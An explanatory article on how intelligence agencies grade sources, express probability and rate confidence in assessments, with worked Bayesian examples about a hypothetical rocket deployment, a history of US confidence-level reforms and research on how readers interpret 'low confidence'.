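# Low-confidence intelligence assessments and how planners should act on them

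## What an intelligence assessment is and why it can be wrong

An intelligence assessment is an agency's written conclusion about something it cannot observe directly, such as how many missiles a rival owns or whether a neighbour is about to attack. Governments and armies rely on assessments because they often have to decide before anyone can know the facts. A planner is anyone who must turn an assessment into a decision or a plan, from a staff officer to a head of government.

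An assessment can be wrong even when everyone who worked on it did the job properly. Agencies know this, and some mark conclusions with a weak basis as "low confidence". In *Individual Reasoning*, the psychologist Barbara Spellman (2011) quotes Thomas Fingar, a former chairman of the US National Intelligence Council, whose description of analysis includes the modest aim to "reduce uncertainty". How much uncertainty remains depends mostly on how the evidence reached the analyst and what evidence never did.

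### From a railway yard to a planner's desk

Suppose a government suspects that a neighbouring state has moved a rocket battalion into a forest near the border. In *How the IC Works*, the US Intelligence Community, a federation of 18 agencies and offices, divides the usual process for assessing such a suspicion into six steps: planning, collection, processing, analysis, dissemination and evaluation.

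Planning starts with the policymakers who need the answer. They set priorities, which officials turn into requirements for the collectors. For example, human intelligence might come from a railway worker who secretly works for the government's spy service and tells his handler that nine days ago he saw flatcars with long, covered loads leave his yard at night, heading for the border. Signals intelligence might add an intercepted call in which a supply officer complains about fuel for "the new people" in the woods. Imagery intelligence might add a satellite photograph of fresh tracks and some netting at the edge of the trees. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *What is Intelligence?* lists six such disciplines, including the reading of public material. Most human intelligence is also collected openly, by debriefers and military attachés.

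All of this is still raw intelligence, because nobody has examined it thoroughly. To make it usable, a linguist translates the call, and someone makes the railway worker's story clear enough for a stranger to follow. Then an analyst considers what the pieces mean together. None of them shows a rocket. The worker saw tarpaulins, the supply officer never said who the new people were, and the netting could cover trucks. The analyst adds what the agency already knows about the battalion and writes something like "the neighbour has probably moved a rocket battalion into the forest". That sentence and its supporting text are the assessment, which counts as finished intelligence.

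The planner gets the sentence, and a later paragraph may or may not mention the tarpaulins and the nine days. Some intelligence products rely on a single type of collection, while "all-source" products draw on every type available, so it helps to find out which kind the planner has received. Planners who want more information can ask for it, as analysts do when they spot a gap, and the request starts the intelligence cycle again.

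Haste can weaken an assessment. Writing as a senior analyst in US naval intelligence, Justin Edmondson argues in *Judgment Under tempo* that digital platforms that reward speed and legibility gradually make restraint harder to sustain. He adds that this pressure rarely shows up as an immediate error, which would make it hard for a planner to notice.

### Why the evidence is fragmentary

Two centuries ago, the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz wrote in *On War* that much of the information a commander receives is contradictory, that even more is false, and that "by far the greatest part is of a doubtful character".

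Many modern readers know the passage from Michael Howard and Peter Paret's harsher translation, which has "most intelligence is false" where two earlier English versions have "most reports are false". Victor Rosello, a US Army intelligence officer, objected to the change in *Clausewitz's Contempt for Intelligence* (1991). He argued that Clausewitz was complaining about undigested reports and may never have seen anyone produce finished intelligence, since commanders of the period mostly acted as their own analysts. Paret replied that nobody in Clausewitz's day distinguished between the two, and that "intelligence" is the closest modern word. Whoever is right about the German, Rosello's reading is safer for a planner, because Clausewitz was describing incoming reports and gave no error rate for finished assessments.

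Clausewitz also had an unusually good opponent. When he first met Napoleon's army, in 1806, the Prussians were late in ordering their cavalry to scout, reports from the front were confused, and the French eventually captured him. Rosello describes how Napoleon kept his opponents uninformed by censoring newspapers, closing borders, detaining travellers and sending large numbers of light cavalry ahead of his columns to hide them from view.

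Concealment of this kind leaves analysts without information. Deception is worse because it can lead them to a false conclusion. Napoleon launched secondary offensives partly to confuse his enemies. Michael Elieson (2026), in *The Enduring Nature of Intelligence*, recalls the bread ovens that George Washington used as a deception during the American Revolution. This kind of deception works well because a spy who reports the ovens is telling the truth, so checking the spy's honesty would not expose it.

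In *Spook Heuristics*, a short essay on how analysts think, Eric Raymond (2026) argues that it helps to learn where and how each source fails. He recommends writing down, repeatedly over months or years, what one would expect to observe if a source's report were true, then using the pattern of failed predictions to decide which kinds of claim to discount. He considers even lies useful, because what an adversary wants others to believe can be a clue to its plans. The method needs a long record, which a new agent in a new crisis does not have.

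An assessment can also be wrong because the information behind it is old. Napoleon kept moving divisions and brigades between his larger formations, so an enemy who managed to learn their make-up soon had outdated information. Similarly, the nine-day-old sighting in the railway yard may be accurate about that night, but the rockets travel by rail and could have left since. By contrast, a report on a bridge's load limit would probably still be accurate next year.

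Gaps are harder to see than bad reports because nothing marks the place where a report should have been. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) collects articles that Richards Heuer wrote for the CIA's analysts between 1978 and 1986. In the chapter *Biases in Evaluation of Evidence*, he warned that people seldom take the absence of evidence into account, and that they are too impressed by consistent evidence and not careful enough about whether it is reliable. Three thin reports that agree can therefore feel like a solid case, and the analyst may never ask why no one has seen a rocket crew in the nearest village. Heuer added that vivid, concrete detail tends to outweigh statistical information that may be worth more, and that people often keep an impression even after the evidence for it has been totally discredited.

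Sources also repeat one another. The railway worker tells his cousin, the cousin tells a journalist, and a military attaché reads the newspaper and sends home a report. An allied service, which also hears from the cousin, passes on its own version without naming him, to protect him. The analyst now has four reports that agree, but they all come from one man who saw some tarpaulins. This is hard to detect because services keep their sources secret. Clausewitz thought an officer was lucky when reports contradicted each other, because contradiction forces scrutiny. He thought it was much worse when "one report supports another, confirms it, magnifies it", until the officer acts in a hurry on what turns out to be lies and exaggerations. He also thought the errors leaned toward bad news, because people believe it more readily than good news and tend to exaggerate it.

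### Facts, and choices nobody has made yet

So far the question has been whether the rockets are in the forest, which someone with a good enough view could find out. Whether the neighbour will fire them is a different kind of question, because its leader may not have decided yet. In that case, there is no decision for an agent to discover.

In Smithsonian magazine's *Risks and Riddles*, Gregory Treverton, a former vice chairman of the National Intelligence Council, divides intelligence questions into puzzles and mysteries. The number of Soviet missiles was a puzzle, and the United States spent billions of dollars on satellites and other systems to solve it. A mystery depends on the future interaction of many factors, and analysts can only frame it by identifying the factors that matter and asking how they have interacted before. Some of those factors may lie on the planner's own side. Treverton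 points out that the hijackers of September 11, 2001 chose their method because they had found gaps in American aviation defences.

His example of a mistake is Iraq. He writes that US agencies treated Saddam Hussein's supposed weapons as a puzzle and got it wrong. Had they treated them as a mystery, they might have asked whether Saddam feared his local enemies more than the United States and was boasting of weapons he did not have. This argument is made in hindsight, and Iraq does not fit neatly into either category. Whether the weapons existed was a discoverable fact, but the evidence depended on what Saddam chose to show and hide, so analysts needed a view of his motives to interpret it.

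Raymond advises analysts to start with capabilities and put off the question of intentions for as long as they can, because intentions are volatile and people tend to project their own way of thinking onto strangers. If a country is rapidly building amphibious assault ships, the analyst works out how an invasion of each country within reach would unfold, and only later ranks those scenarios by what the builder seems to want. This is a sensible way to avoid fixing on an early guess. Yet Raymond also takes the ships as grounds for believing that the country intends to invade someone soon, which is already a judgment about intentions, since a state might build them to deter or to bargain. David Manheim, commenting on the essay, noted that a suspected terrorist's capability is easy to determine but their motivation is far harder, and that investigators who look at capability first can end up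 inducing a suspect to do something that indicates guilt.

For a planner, the practical difference is in how much it helps to collect more intelligence. Another satellite pass might establish where the rockets are, but at most it will change the estimated odds of what their owner does next month.

### Probability and the weight of a report

When an analyst gives a 60% probability that a battalion is in a forest, the figure is a degree of belief. It expresses how likely the analyst thinks the statement is to be true, given what they know. Two analysts with different information can give different probabilities without either having made a mistake, and each should revise their estimate when new evidence arrives.

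Bayes' rule governs how much new evidence should change an assessment. A Smithsonian magazine essay describes the rule as a technique for adjusting subjective probabilities when new evidence is inconclusive, and compares using it to the way a doctor starts from a patient's history and revises a diagnosis with each test.

The starting point is the base rate: how often the thing happens in comparable cases, before anyone looks at the evidence in this one. Say that in one tense period out of five, the neighbour has moved rockets into the forest. The base rate is 20%. It is easier to work with odds, which set the chance that a claim is true against the chance that it is false, so 20% becomes 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. The other ingredient is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Then

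odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose the railway worker's report is three times as likely when the rockets have moved as when they have not. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 4 by three gives odds of 3 to 4, which is a 3 in 7 chance, or about 43%, that the rockets have moved.

Decent evidence can more than double the probability of a claim and still leave it more likely false than true. Suppose the rockets are in the forest during 200 of 1,000 tense periods. A report like this one might turn up in 60% of the periods when they are there and 20% of the periods when they are not, since railways carry many other long things under tarpaulins. That makes 120 correct reports and 160 false alarms. The rockets are therefore there in 120 of the 280 periods with a report, so the report raises the probability from 20% to 43%.

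The base rate matters as much as the report. If the neighbour had moved its rockets in only one period out of twenty, the same report would raise the probability to about 14%. The absence of a report is also evidence, of a kind that Heuer found people neglect. With the figures above, a period without a report should lower the probability from 20% to 11%. Deception lowers the likelihood ratio. If the neighbour sends decoy loads through the yard so often that the report is equally likely whether or not the rockets move, the ratio falls to 1 and the report should not change the probability, even if the railway worker is honest.

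If a second report is equally strong and independent of the first, the analyst multiplies the odds by three again, from 3 to 4 to 9 to 4, which is a probability of 69%. Two reports are independent if, once it is known whether the rockets are in the forest, learning of one report doesn't change the probability of the other. The attaché's newspaper story is not independent, because it was bound to follow once the railway worker had talked, whether or not he was right. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the odds stay at 3 to 4. Many real cases fall in between, such as when two agents saw different trains but heard the same rumour about what was on them.

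| Evidence in hand | Likelihood ratio of the latest item | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | none | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| One report | 3 | 3 to 4 | 43% |
| Plus a second, independent report | 3 | 9 to 4 | 69% |
| Plus a second report that partly overlaps | 1.5 | 9 to 8 | 53% |
| Plus a second report that copies the first | 1 | 3 to 4 | 43% |

An analyst who mistakes the copy for an independent report will therefore write 69% when the evidence supports 43%. This is worth working out on paper. Spellman recounts that psychologists in the mid-20th century thought people were "intuitive statisticians", until research on mental shortcuts and biases changed that view.

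The arithmetic is exact, but its inputs are judgements, because someone has to choose which past periods count as comparable and estimate the ratio of three. If the true ratio could be anywhere from two to five, the probability after the first report could be anywhere from 33% to 56%. One analyst may reach 43% from a long record and well-tested sources, while another may reach it from one railway worker's report and a guess. Agencies therefore rate the probability that a claim is true separately from their confidence in that judgement, which is low, moderate or high depending on how sound its basis is.

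## How agencies grade sources, probability and confidence

Before a sentence marked "low confidence" reaches a planner, collectors and analysts have usually graded the raw report and its source, chosen a term for how probable the conclusion is, and rated how sound the basis for that probability is. No formula converts any of these three grades into another.

### Grading the report

Many Western services grade raw reports with the Admiralty code, which the British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed during the Second World War. NATO's intelligence doctrine now includes it. An evaluator gives each report a letter for the reliability of the source and a number for the credibility of the information. The following scale is a shortened form of the US Army's version, which comes from the field manual FM 2-22.3 and is reproduced in the encyclopedia article *Intelligence source and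 information reliability*.

| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reliable: no doubts, complete record of reliability | 1 | Confirmed by independent sources, logical, consistent with other information |
| B | Usually reliable: minor doubts, mostly valid information | 2 | Probably true: unconfirmed, but logical and consistent |
| C | Fairly reliable: doubts, some valid information | 3 | Possibly true: unconfirmed, reasonably logical, agrees with some other information |
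| D | Not usually reliable: significant doubts, some valid information | 4 | Doubtful: unconfirmed, possible but not logical, nothing else on the subject |
| E | Unreliable: history of invalid information | 5 | Improbable: not logical, contradicts other information |
| F | Unknown: too little information to evaluate | 6 | Unknown: no basis for a judgement |

According to *The Admiralty Code / NATO 6x6 System*, from the research blog pangearesearch, a B2 report comes from a source with a strong track record and fits other reporting, but nobody has independently confirmed it. The code grades the source separately from the information because an honest clerk can repeat a rumour, and even a known liar may hand over a genuine document.

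F and 6 come last on their scales, but they mean that the evaluator cannot judge the source (F) or the information (6). A reader who takes the letters as a ranking will treat a new agent (F) as worse than a known fabricator (E). The army's definitions of C and D both describe someone who has "provided valid information in the past" and differ only in whether the doubts are "significant", so two careful evaluators could easily give the same person different letters.

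The letter also depends on someone having checked the source's earlier reports. An opponent who controls a source can exploit this by letting him send true but unimportant information until he has earned a B. For the number, a report gets a 2 only if it fits what the agency already has, so an accurate report of a surprise move may get a 5. A 1 requires independent confirmation, but an evaluator who had never heard of the railway worker's cousin would mistake the newspaper, the attaché and the allied service for independent sources.

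For anyone estimating a probability, the biggest gap is that neither mark is a likelihood ratio. An A1 grade supports the claim that tarpaulins were seen, but the analyst has to estimate separately how often they would be seen if no rockets had moved.

US rules call for more than a two-character source grade in a finished assessment. The main rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Analysts should describe whatever affects the quality of their sources, such as the age of the information, the source's access and motives, and possible deception. The directive also strongly encourages a summary of the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a whole, including which ones matter most to the main judgements. A planner who finds such a summary should read it before the judgements,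 because it may be the only place that describes weaknesses in the evidence.

### Choosing the probability term

Most agencies want analysts to express probabilities in words. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) explains that most intelligence judgements do not come from quantitative data, so a figure such as 55% would look too precise. To keep readers from interpreting the same word differently, both the US and the UK use a fixed list of terms, each with a percentage range. The British list is called the Probability Yardstick.

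| US terms (ICD 203) | US range | UK terms (Yardstick) | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | about 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | about 40% to under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | about 55–75% |
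| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | about 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | about 95% to under 100% |

The US probability ranges touch, while the British ones have gaps of about five points between them. An American analyst who puts a claim at 78% writes "likely", but a British analyst has to round down to "likely" or up to "highly likely".

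The lists differ most around the middle. The US list has a term for an even chance, but the UK list doesn't, because "realistic possibility" stops short of 50% and "likely" starts at about 55%. A British analyst who sees an even chance therefore has to choose a term for a higher or lower probability. Just below the middle, at 43% for example, an American analyst writes "unlikely" and a British analyst writes "realistic possibility", which many people would take as a reason to prepare. A joint headquarters can safely convert a British "unlikely" to an American "unlikely", because the British range lies entirely inside the American one, but an American "unlikely" could correspond to any of three British terms.

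The US list gives two sets of synonyms, and an analyst who mixes the sets must note that the paired terms mean the same thing. British guidance warns against sentences such as "if X were to occur then Y might happen", which imply a judgement without stating one.

Analysts do not always follow the lists. A former US analyst, writing in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, recalls writing and editing thousands of assessments, of which only a tiny percentage used the ICD 203 scale. This is one person's recollection, but if it is typical, "likely" in an American assessment may just be ordinary English, with no range behind it. The analyst wants four bands instead of seven because nobody can forecast human behaviour in five-point steps. The directive does not demand that much precision throughout, since "likely" and "unlikely" are each 25 points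 wide. Even strict use of a scale may not be enough. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, found support for the view that agencies' current methods fail to align what writers and readers mean.

### Rating the confidence

The confidence level is supposed to separate a 43% based on a long record from a 43% based on one report and a guess.

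British analysts give each key judgement an Analytical Confidence Rating of high, moderate or low. They use a standard evaluation tool that covers three categories:

- **Information base:** the information and sources behind the assessment.
- **Analytical rigour:** how the analysts examined that information.
- **Complexity and volatility:** how the subject itself affects the assessment, including how fast the situation is changing.

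The UK government describes the rating as a measure of the "soundness and stability" of the foundations. Stability matters because an assessment with excellent sources can still be fragile if events are moving quickly. The published guidance does not explain how the three categories combine into one rating. However, it pairs each rating with a written statement of what uncertainty remains, what effect it has and, where appropriate, how to increase confidence. A companion document, the UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025), adds that analysts should, where appropriate, identify signs and collection opportunities that would change their uncertainty. (PHIA is the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, the office behind both documents.)

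In the US, the best-known definitions come from the National Intelligence Council, which produces the formal estimates that all the agencies contribute to. Since 2005 it has explained its terms in a text box called "What We Mean When We Say", which Marchio (2014), in *If the Weatherman Can*, reproduces. The definitions amount to this:

- **High confidence** generally means that the judgement has high-quality information behind it, that the nature of the issue allows a solid judgement, or both. It can still be wrong.
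- **Moderate confidence** generally means that the information is plausible and credibly sourced, but is not good enough or well enough corroborated for a higher rating.
- **Low confidence** generally means one of three things: the information is of questionable credibility or plausibility, it is too fragmented or poorly corroborated to support solid inferences, or the analysts have significant concerns about the sources.

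These definitions are mostly about information. A forecast of what a well-observed but impulsive leader will do next month could get a low rating in Britain because the situation is volatile, but the council's definition of low confidence does not obviously cover it. In the same text box, the council reserves "might" for cases where analysts cannot assess the probability, generally because information is missing or sketchy. Planners should therefore not read "might" in these estimates as a low probability.

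The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) issued its own note, *Calibrating Analytic Confidence*, in July 2008. A paper by researchers at the National Intelligence University, released by ODNI (2024), cites that note in comparing the agencies' criteria. All the agencies gave the most weight to the quality of the sources. Some also considered the number and type of assumptions, the difficulty of the question, and the potential for deception. If an assessment has good sources but depends on several untested assumptions, an agency that looks mainly at sources might therefore assign it high confidence, while one that also weighs assumptions might assign it moderate confidence.

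ICD 203 does not define low, moderate or high confidence, and analysts may describe their confidence in ordinary words instead. They must explain why their major judgements are uncertain, covering both the probability and their confidence in its basis. They may base their confidence on their logic, the quantity and quality of their sources, and their understanding of the topic. They should also identify the causes of uncertainty, such as old or missing information, and explain how far a judgement depends on assumptions.

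Analysts who state a confidence level must not put it in the same sentence as a probability term, because readers could confuse the two. In "We assess with low confidence that the neighbour has probably moved its rockets", for example, a reader could take "low confidence" as a correction to "probably". The analyst has to give the probability in one sentence and the confidence, with its reasons, in another.

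The directive also tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements in order to reduce the risk of being wrong. This is one good reason to have a label for low confidence. Without one, an analyst with thin evidence would have to keep quiet or sound surer than the evidence allows.

### One report, from the railway yard to the finished assessment

Suppose the railway worker's report arrives before the intercepted call and the satellite photograph. The service could check two of his six earlier reports, and both were right, so the evaluator grades him C. His account is reasonably logical and agrees with an old file showing that the army uses this line, but nobody else has reported the train. The evaluator therefore grades the information 3, and the report reaches the analyst as C3.

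The analyst cannot look up a probability for C3, so relies on the earlier calculation, in which the report raised the probability from 20% to 43%. An analyst who concluded from the same report that the rockets had "probably" moved would have been claiming a probability of at least 55%.

Under ICD 203, 43% is "unlikely". The starting figure, 20%, is on the border between "very unlikely" and "unlikely", so an American reader might see the same word before and after a report that more than doubled the probability. In Britain the term would move up two bands, from "highly unlikely" to "realistic possibility". ICD 203 partly addresses this by requiring analysts to explain how a major judgement differs from earlier ones, but that only helps if they mention a change that the wording doesn't show.

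The analyst then rates confidence, using the three British categories as a checklist, which works well here. The information base is one man's nine-day-old sighting of loads he could not identify. On rigour, the analyst has considered trucks and bridging equipment as alternatives, but the likelihood ratio of three is mostly a guess, and the resulting range of 33% to 56% overlaps three US probability bands. The situation is also volatile, because the rockets could have left since the sighting. The neighbour could also have sent a decoy. Confidence is therefore low, and it would also be low under the National Intelligence Council's definition, because the information is fragmentary and uncorroborated.

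The finished assessment might read:

> The neighbour is unlikely to have moved a rocket battalion into the forest, but the chance is about twice what we estimated last month. We have low confidence in this judgement because it depends on one source's nine-day-old sighting of covered loads, which we cannot corroborate. A photograph of launch vehicles, or an independent report of rocket crews nearby, would substantially raise our estimate.

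A British analyst would begin with "There is a realistic possibility that the neighbour has moved" and add a low confidence rating, giving the same reasons. Neither version mentions 43% or C3, so a planner who wants them has to ask.

### How the system developed

Agencies standardised probability terms long before confidence levels. In 1964 Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, published an essay called "Words of Estimative Probability". He divided his colleagues into "poets", who distrusted numbers in estimates, and "mathematicians", who wanted them. He tied five expressions to percentages, in a table that Marchio reprints:

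| Kent's expression | Percentage | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | about 6 points either way |
| Probable | 75% | about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50% | about 10 |
| Probably not | 30% | about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | about 5 |

Kent defined "probable" as 63% to 87%, higher than the 55–80% on today's US scale, so readers should not apply the current ranges to an old estimate. Military analysts were the most willing to adopt his vocabulary. When General Daniel Graham reorganised DIA's estimates, the agency printed Kent's table inside the cover.

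The essay does not discuss confidence. According to the National Intelligence University researchers, US analysts first used confidence levels for estimated numbers, much as a statistician gives a margin of error. A 1953 paper on Soviet production, for example, recommended revising each figure to show how much confidence analysts had in it. Analysts later applied the idea to claims such as "the rockets have moved", but without the formulas that give a margin of error its meaning.

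In the early 1970s senior readers grew impatient with how intelligence reports conveyed uncertainty. Andrew Marshall, who led a White House committee that reviewed intelligence from the reader's point of view, wrote in 1973 that the current methods were unsatisfactory. Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Ellsworth and his aide Anthony Cordesman pressed for numbers and objected to phrases such as "it is believed". General Samuel Wilson, who became DIA's director in 1976, remembered arguing that if a weatherman could use numbers, analysts could do better too.

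In January 1976 DIA began a trial in which analysts, in selected reports, gave a percentage for the probability of a judgement and a letter for their confidence in the source material (A for high, B for medium, C for low). This separated probability from confidence, much as agencies do now. At the end of the trial the agency surveyed 750 readers and received 128 replies. Most respondents liked the percentages and thought they made briefings more credible, but there was "little enthusiasm" for the letters. With so few replies, the survey is weak evidence of what the other readers thought. In July DIA dropped the letters and extended percentages to all major judgements in its short notices. It kept the percentages until at least August 1977, and probably for about two years after that.

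Marchio found no definitive explanation in the archives for why the percentages ended, but he gives several likely ones. Ellsworth left in January 1977 and Wilson seven months later, and Marshall's committee had already gone. General Eugene Tighe, the next DIA director, doubted that the method would work or be useful. Some analysts worried that a percentage would make a hunch look like a measurement. One who had written the notices recalled too little training and no consistent record of whether the judgements proved right. The lack of a consistent record seems especially serious, because an agency that does not check its 70% judgements cannot know whether about 70% of them prove right. Demand may also have been weaker than Ellsworth's complaints implied. The 97 producers and readers of intelligence interviewed for a 1977 study showed little concern about the traditional wording, although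 they admitted that the words meant different things to different people.

US agencies eventually went against both preferences in the DIA survey, returning to words for probability and making confidence grades common. They also kept confusing probability with confidence. In 1984, for example, during an argument over an estimate on Soviet chemical weapons, a committee of weapons analysts produced a "Confidence Level Table" that actually matched probability terms to percentages.

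After the September 11 attacks and the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons, which had used confidence levels without explaining them, Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. The Act called for reviews of finished intelligence that would check, among other things, whether it properly expressed "uncertainties or confidence in analytic judgments". The National Intelligence Council introduced its text box in 2005. In 2007 the first version of ICD 203 required analysts to state their level of confidence and explain the basis for it, but it did not define the levels. ODNI staff drafted standards for assigning uncertainty in 2007 and 2008, but nobody approved them as policy.

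The rule about separate sentences grew out of complaints from senior readers. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, ordered the council and contributors to the President's Daily Brief to state probability and confidence separately. He described confidence as the degree of conviction in a judgement, which mainly reflected trust in the sources. The January 2015 version of ICD 203 extended this rule to all the agencies and added the seven probability bands. Since then analysts have had to state their confidence in the basis for a judgement, rather than in the judgement itself as they did in 2007.

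### Confusion, and four ways to respond

The National Intelligence University researchers, who finished their paper in 2019, thought these reforms had largely failed. Agencies were still issuing new notes on the subject in December 2018, and analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. The researchers attributed much of the confusion to the difficulty of separating probability from confidence, since both depend on the same factors, such as the quality of the sources. They set out four options.

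The first option was to keep the levels but have the agencies agree on clear definitions and apply them consistently. The researchers wanted a trial of the revised levels before adoption, with a real possibility of rejecting them. This option assumes that the underlying idea is sound, and the researchers suspected that it was not.

The second option, which the researchers called "refine", was for the agencies to take the concept of confidence levels apart and rebuild it. This might be needed because three levels are too few to show important changes in certainty, or because analysts had borrowed a statistical tool and lost the reasoning that connects the data to the result. The other two options were to replace confidence levels with another way of measuring and conveying uncertainty, or to do nothing. The researchers did not choose among the four. They asked readers to vote and planned a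 second paper on the answers.

Britain's current system, with its common evaluation tool and published categories, resembles the first option. It would not satisfy someone who thinks the concept itself is faulty, but the written statement makes the problem less serious. It is useful for a planner to know that an assessment depends on one nine-day-old sighting, even if nobody can say exactly where "low" ends and "moderate" begins.

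### Whether the US rules changed in 2025 or 2026

There is no public sign that ODNI changed the grading rules in either year. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, the official list, still included ICD 203 in 2026, with a notice that all such policies were under review for compliance with "Executive direction". The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives*, an independent list, still dates ICD 203 to January 2015, although it shows 2025 amendments to two other directives. This list can miss small changes. It omits technical amendments, shown in ODNI's own copy, that concern the official who handles complaints about biased analysis and annual training for analysts.

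Congress has been more active. The intelligence act that became law in December 2025 has sections on an annual survey of analytic objectivity and on training in analytic standards (Senate Intelligence Committee, 2025). The U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 119-51* describes an earlier version of the training provision, which was meant to add instruction on avoiding political bias. None of these provisions changes how analysts grade probability or confidence.

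According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the committee's bill would write ICD 203 into law. Some practitioners would rather update the standards first. A May 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that the standards are still designed for long written reports, and that polished graphics can suggest more certainty than the intelligence supports. Turning the directive into law would give analysts a legal duty to explain their uncertainty, but the directive doesn't define "low confidence," so Congress would have to add a definition if it wanted one.

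## How to read a low-confidence assessment

"Low confidence" means that the basis for a judgment is weak, not that the claim is probably false. An analyst who thinks a claim is probably false says so with the probability term, by writing "unlikely" or something lower. An analyst who has low confidence that the rockets have moved must also have low confidence that they have stayed where they were, because both judgments rest on the same basis. If low confidence meant "probably false", both claims would probably be false, which is impossible because one of them must be true.

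A low-confidence assessment can still be useful. The railway worker's report could support only low confidence, yet it raised the probability of rockets in the forest from 20% to 43%. A planner who ignored it would be left with the worse estimate of 20%.

Readers struggle to interpret confidence levels. In *Probability and confidence*, Duke (2023) ran experiments with 275 and 796 participants. Adding percentage ranges to a report helped participants interpret the probability terms but not the confidence levels, and they could not work out what a confidence level implied about the precision of an estimate. A public health study, *Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making*, found that people trusted information less, and used it less in their decisions, when its evidence was labeled low quality. Giving a reason for the label made no difference. A high-quality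 label had no significant effect compared with no label. If planners react the same way, an agency that labels its evidence as weak will lose influence to one that leaves the rating out.

### Three meanings of confidence

A planner needs to find out what "low confidence" refers to in a given assessment. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* that "confidence" covers three separate ideas: the reliability of the available evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and responsiveness to new information.

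Reliability is how much a judgement depends on facts about the case rather than on the analyst's prior beliefs. It can be high or low at any probability. Someone drawing from a well-shuffled deck has equally good grounds for giving a one in two chance of a black card and a one in thirteen chance of an ace. A forecaster might give a candidate a 50% chance because a rigorous study shows an even race, or because the forecaster hasn't studied the race.

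This difference does not affect the choice in standard decision theory, because a 50% chance supports the same bet either way. But it does affect whether a government can justify the choice, because many people think governments should not harm anyone without concrete evidence. George W. Bush reasoned this way in 2007 when he declined to bomb a suspected Syrian reactor at al-Kibar.

The range of reasonable opinion is how widely informed people could differ about the right probability. It can be wide even when the evidence is good. Climate scientists work from detailed simulations, but those who use different models often reach substantially different results. The range can also be narrow when the evidence is weak, because an analyst with strong prior beliefs may see only one sensible answer. A wide range gives a planner a reason to ask why the analysts disagree, and it is a political problem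 when a decision needs broad consent. Before the invasion of Iraq, State Department analysts disputed the claim that Iraq's purchases of aluminium tubes showed an intent to build uranium centrifuges, and many observers think the government should have answered their objections before it acted.

Responsiveness is how far the estimate could move if analysts collected more information in the time available. Unlike the other two, it depends on the planner's deadline and budget. Any estimate of the chance of a war between the United States and China by 2030 is speculative and open to wide disagreement, but another month of study would probably not change anyone's estimate much. In this sense, an analyst can be quite confident in their estimate. Responsiveness matters most when choosing between acting now and waiting.

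*Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2013) shows what a statement of responsiveness could look like. Suppose analysts see a 70% chance that Osama bin Laden is living in a certain compound. They might add that within a month they have a 35% chance of confirming it, a 15% chance of ruling it out and a 50% chance of learning nothing. Or they might have run out of ways to collect intelligence, and expect their estimate to be somewhere between 60% and 80% at the end of the month. In either case they could write "likely" and "low confidence", but only the first gives the planner much reason to wait. The possible later estimates must average 70% in both cases, because analysts who expect their estimate to rise should raise it now.

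### Whether people can tell the meanings apart

Friedman and Zeckhauser ran two survey experiments. For the first, they recruited 223 national security professionals from a mid-career course at the US National War College, about a third of them civilians. Each participant read about a raid to rescue hostages, a drone strike on a suspected terrorist leader, and restrictions on air travel after a reported plot.

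In the hostage scenario, the researchers randomly varied four factors: whether analysts put the chance that the hostages were in a compound at 60% or 75%, whether they had little or a large amount of reliable evidence, whether they disagreed significantly or minimally, and whether they thought further investigation could substantially change their view. Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, whether to approve the action, whether to gather more information first, whether acting was ethically problematic, and whether it would be hard to defend in public.

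All four factors influenced the answers. Probability, disagreement and responsiveness each had a statistically significant effect on support for acting, and reliability narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.06). As the researchers had predicted, responsiveness had its largest effect on whether participants wanted to wait, twice as large as its effect on any of the other three questions.

Disagreement among the analysts had a less expected effect. When the analysts thought their view could change, participants wanted more information whether the analysts disagreed (an average of 5.3) or agreed (5.2). When the analysts did not expect to change their view, the average fell to 4.3 if they agreed but only to 5.0 if they disagreed. Friedman and Zeckhauser consider this a sensible two-step rule. It could also be a wasteful habit, because participants who were told that the analysts disagreed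 wanted to keep collecting even after the analysts had said it would probably not help.

The second experiment tested whether people without training could make the same distinctions when giving their own estimates. Friedman and Zeckhauser paid 1,000 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online work platform, to each answer ten questions about politics, such as whether Hillary Clinton would win the 2016 presidential election. After giving a probability, participants rated on five-point scales how much reliable information they had, how much reasonable people could disagree, and how much further study might change their answer. They gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time, and in a quarter of cases the ratings differed by at least three points.

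The differences also followed a pattern from question to question, so they did not come just from careless answers. On Clinton's chances, for example, participants typically reported unusually good evidence and an unusually settled view, but also unusually wide room for disagreement. Clinton lost, but the experiment measured whether people could separate the three ideas, not whether their ratings predicted who would be right.

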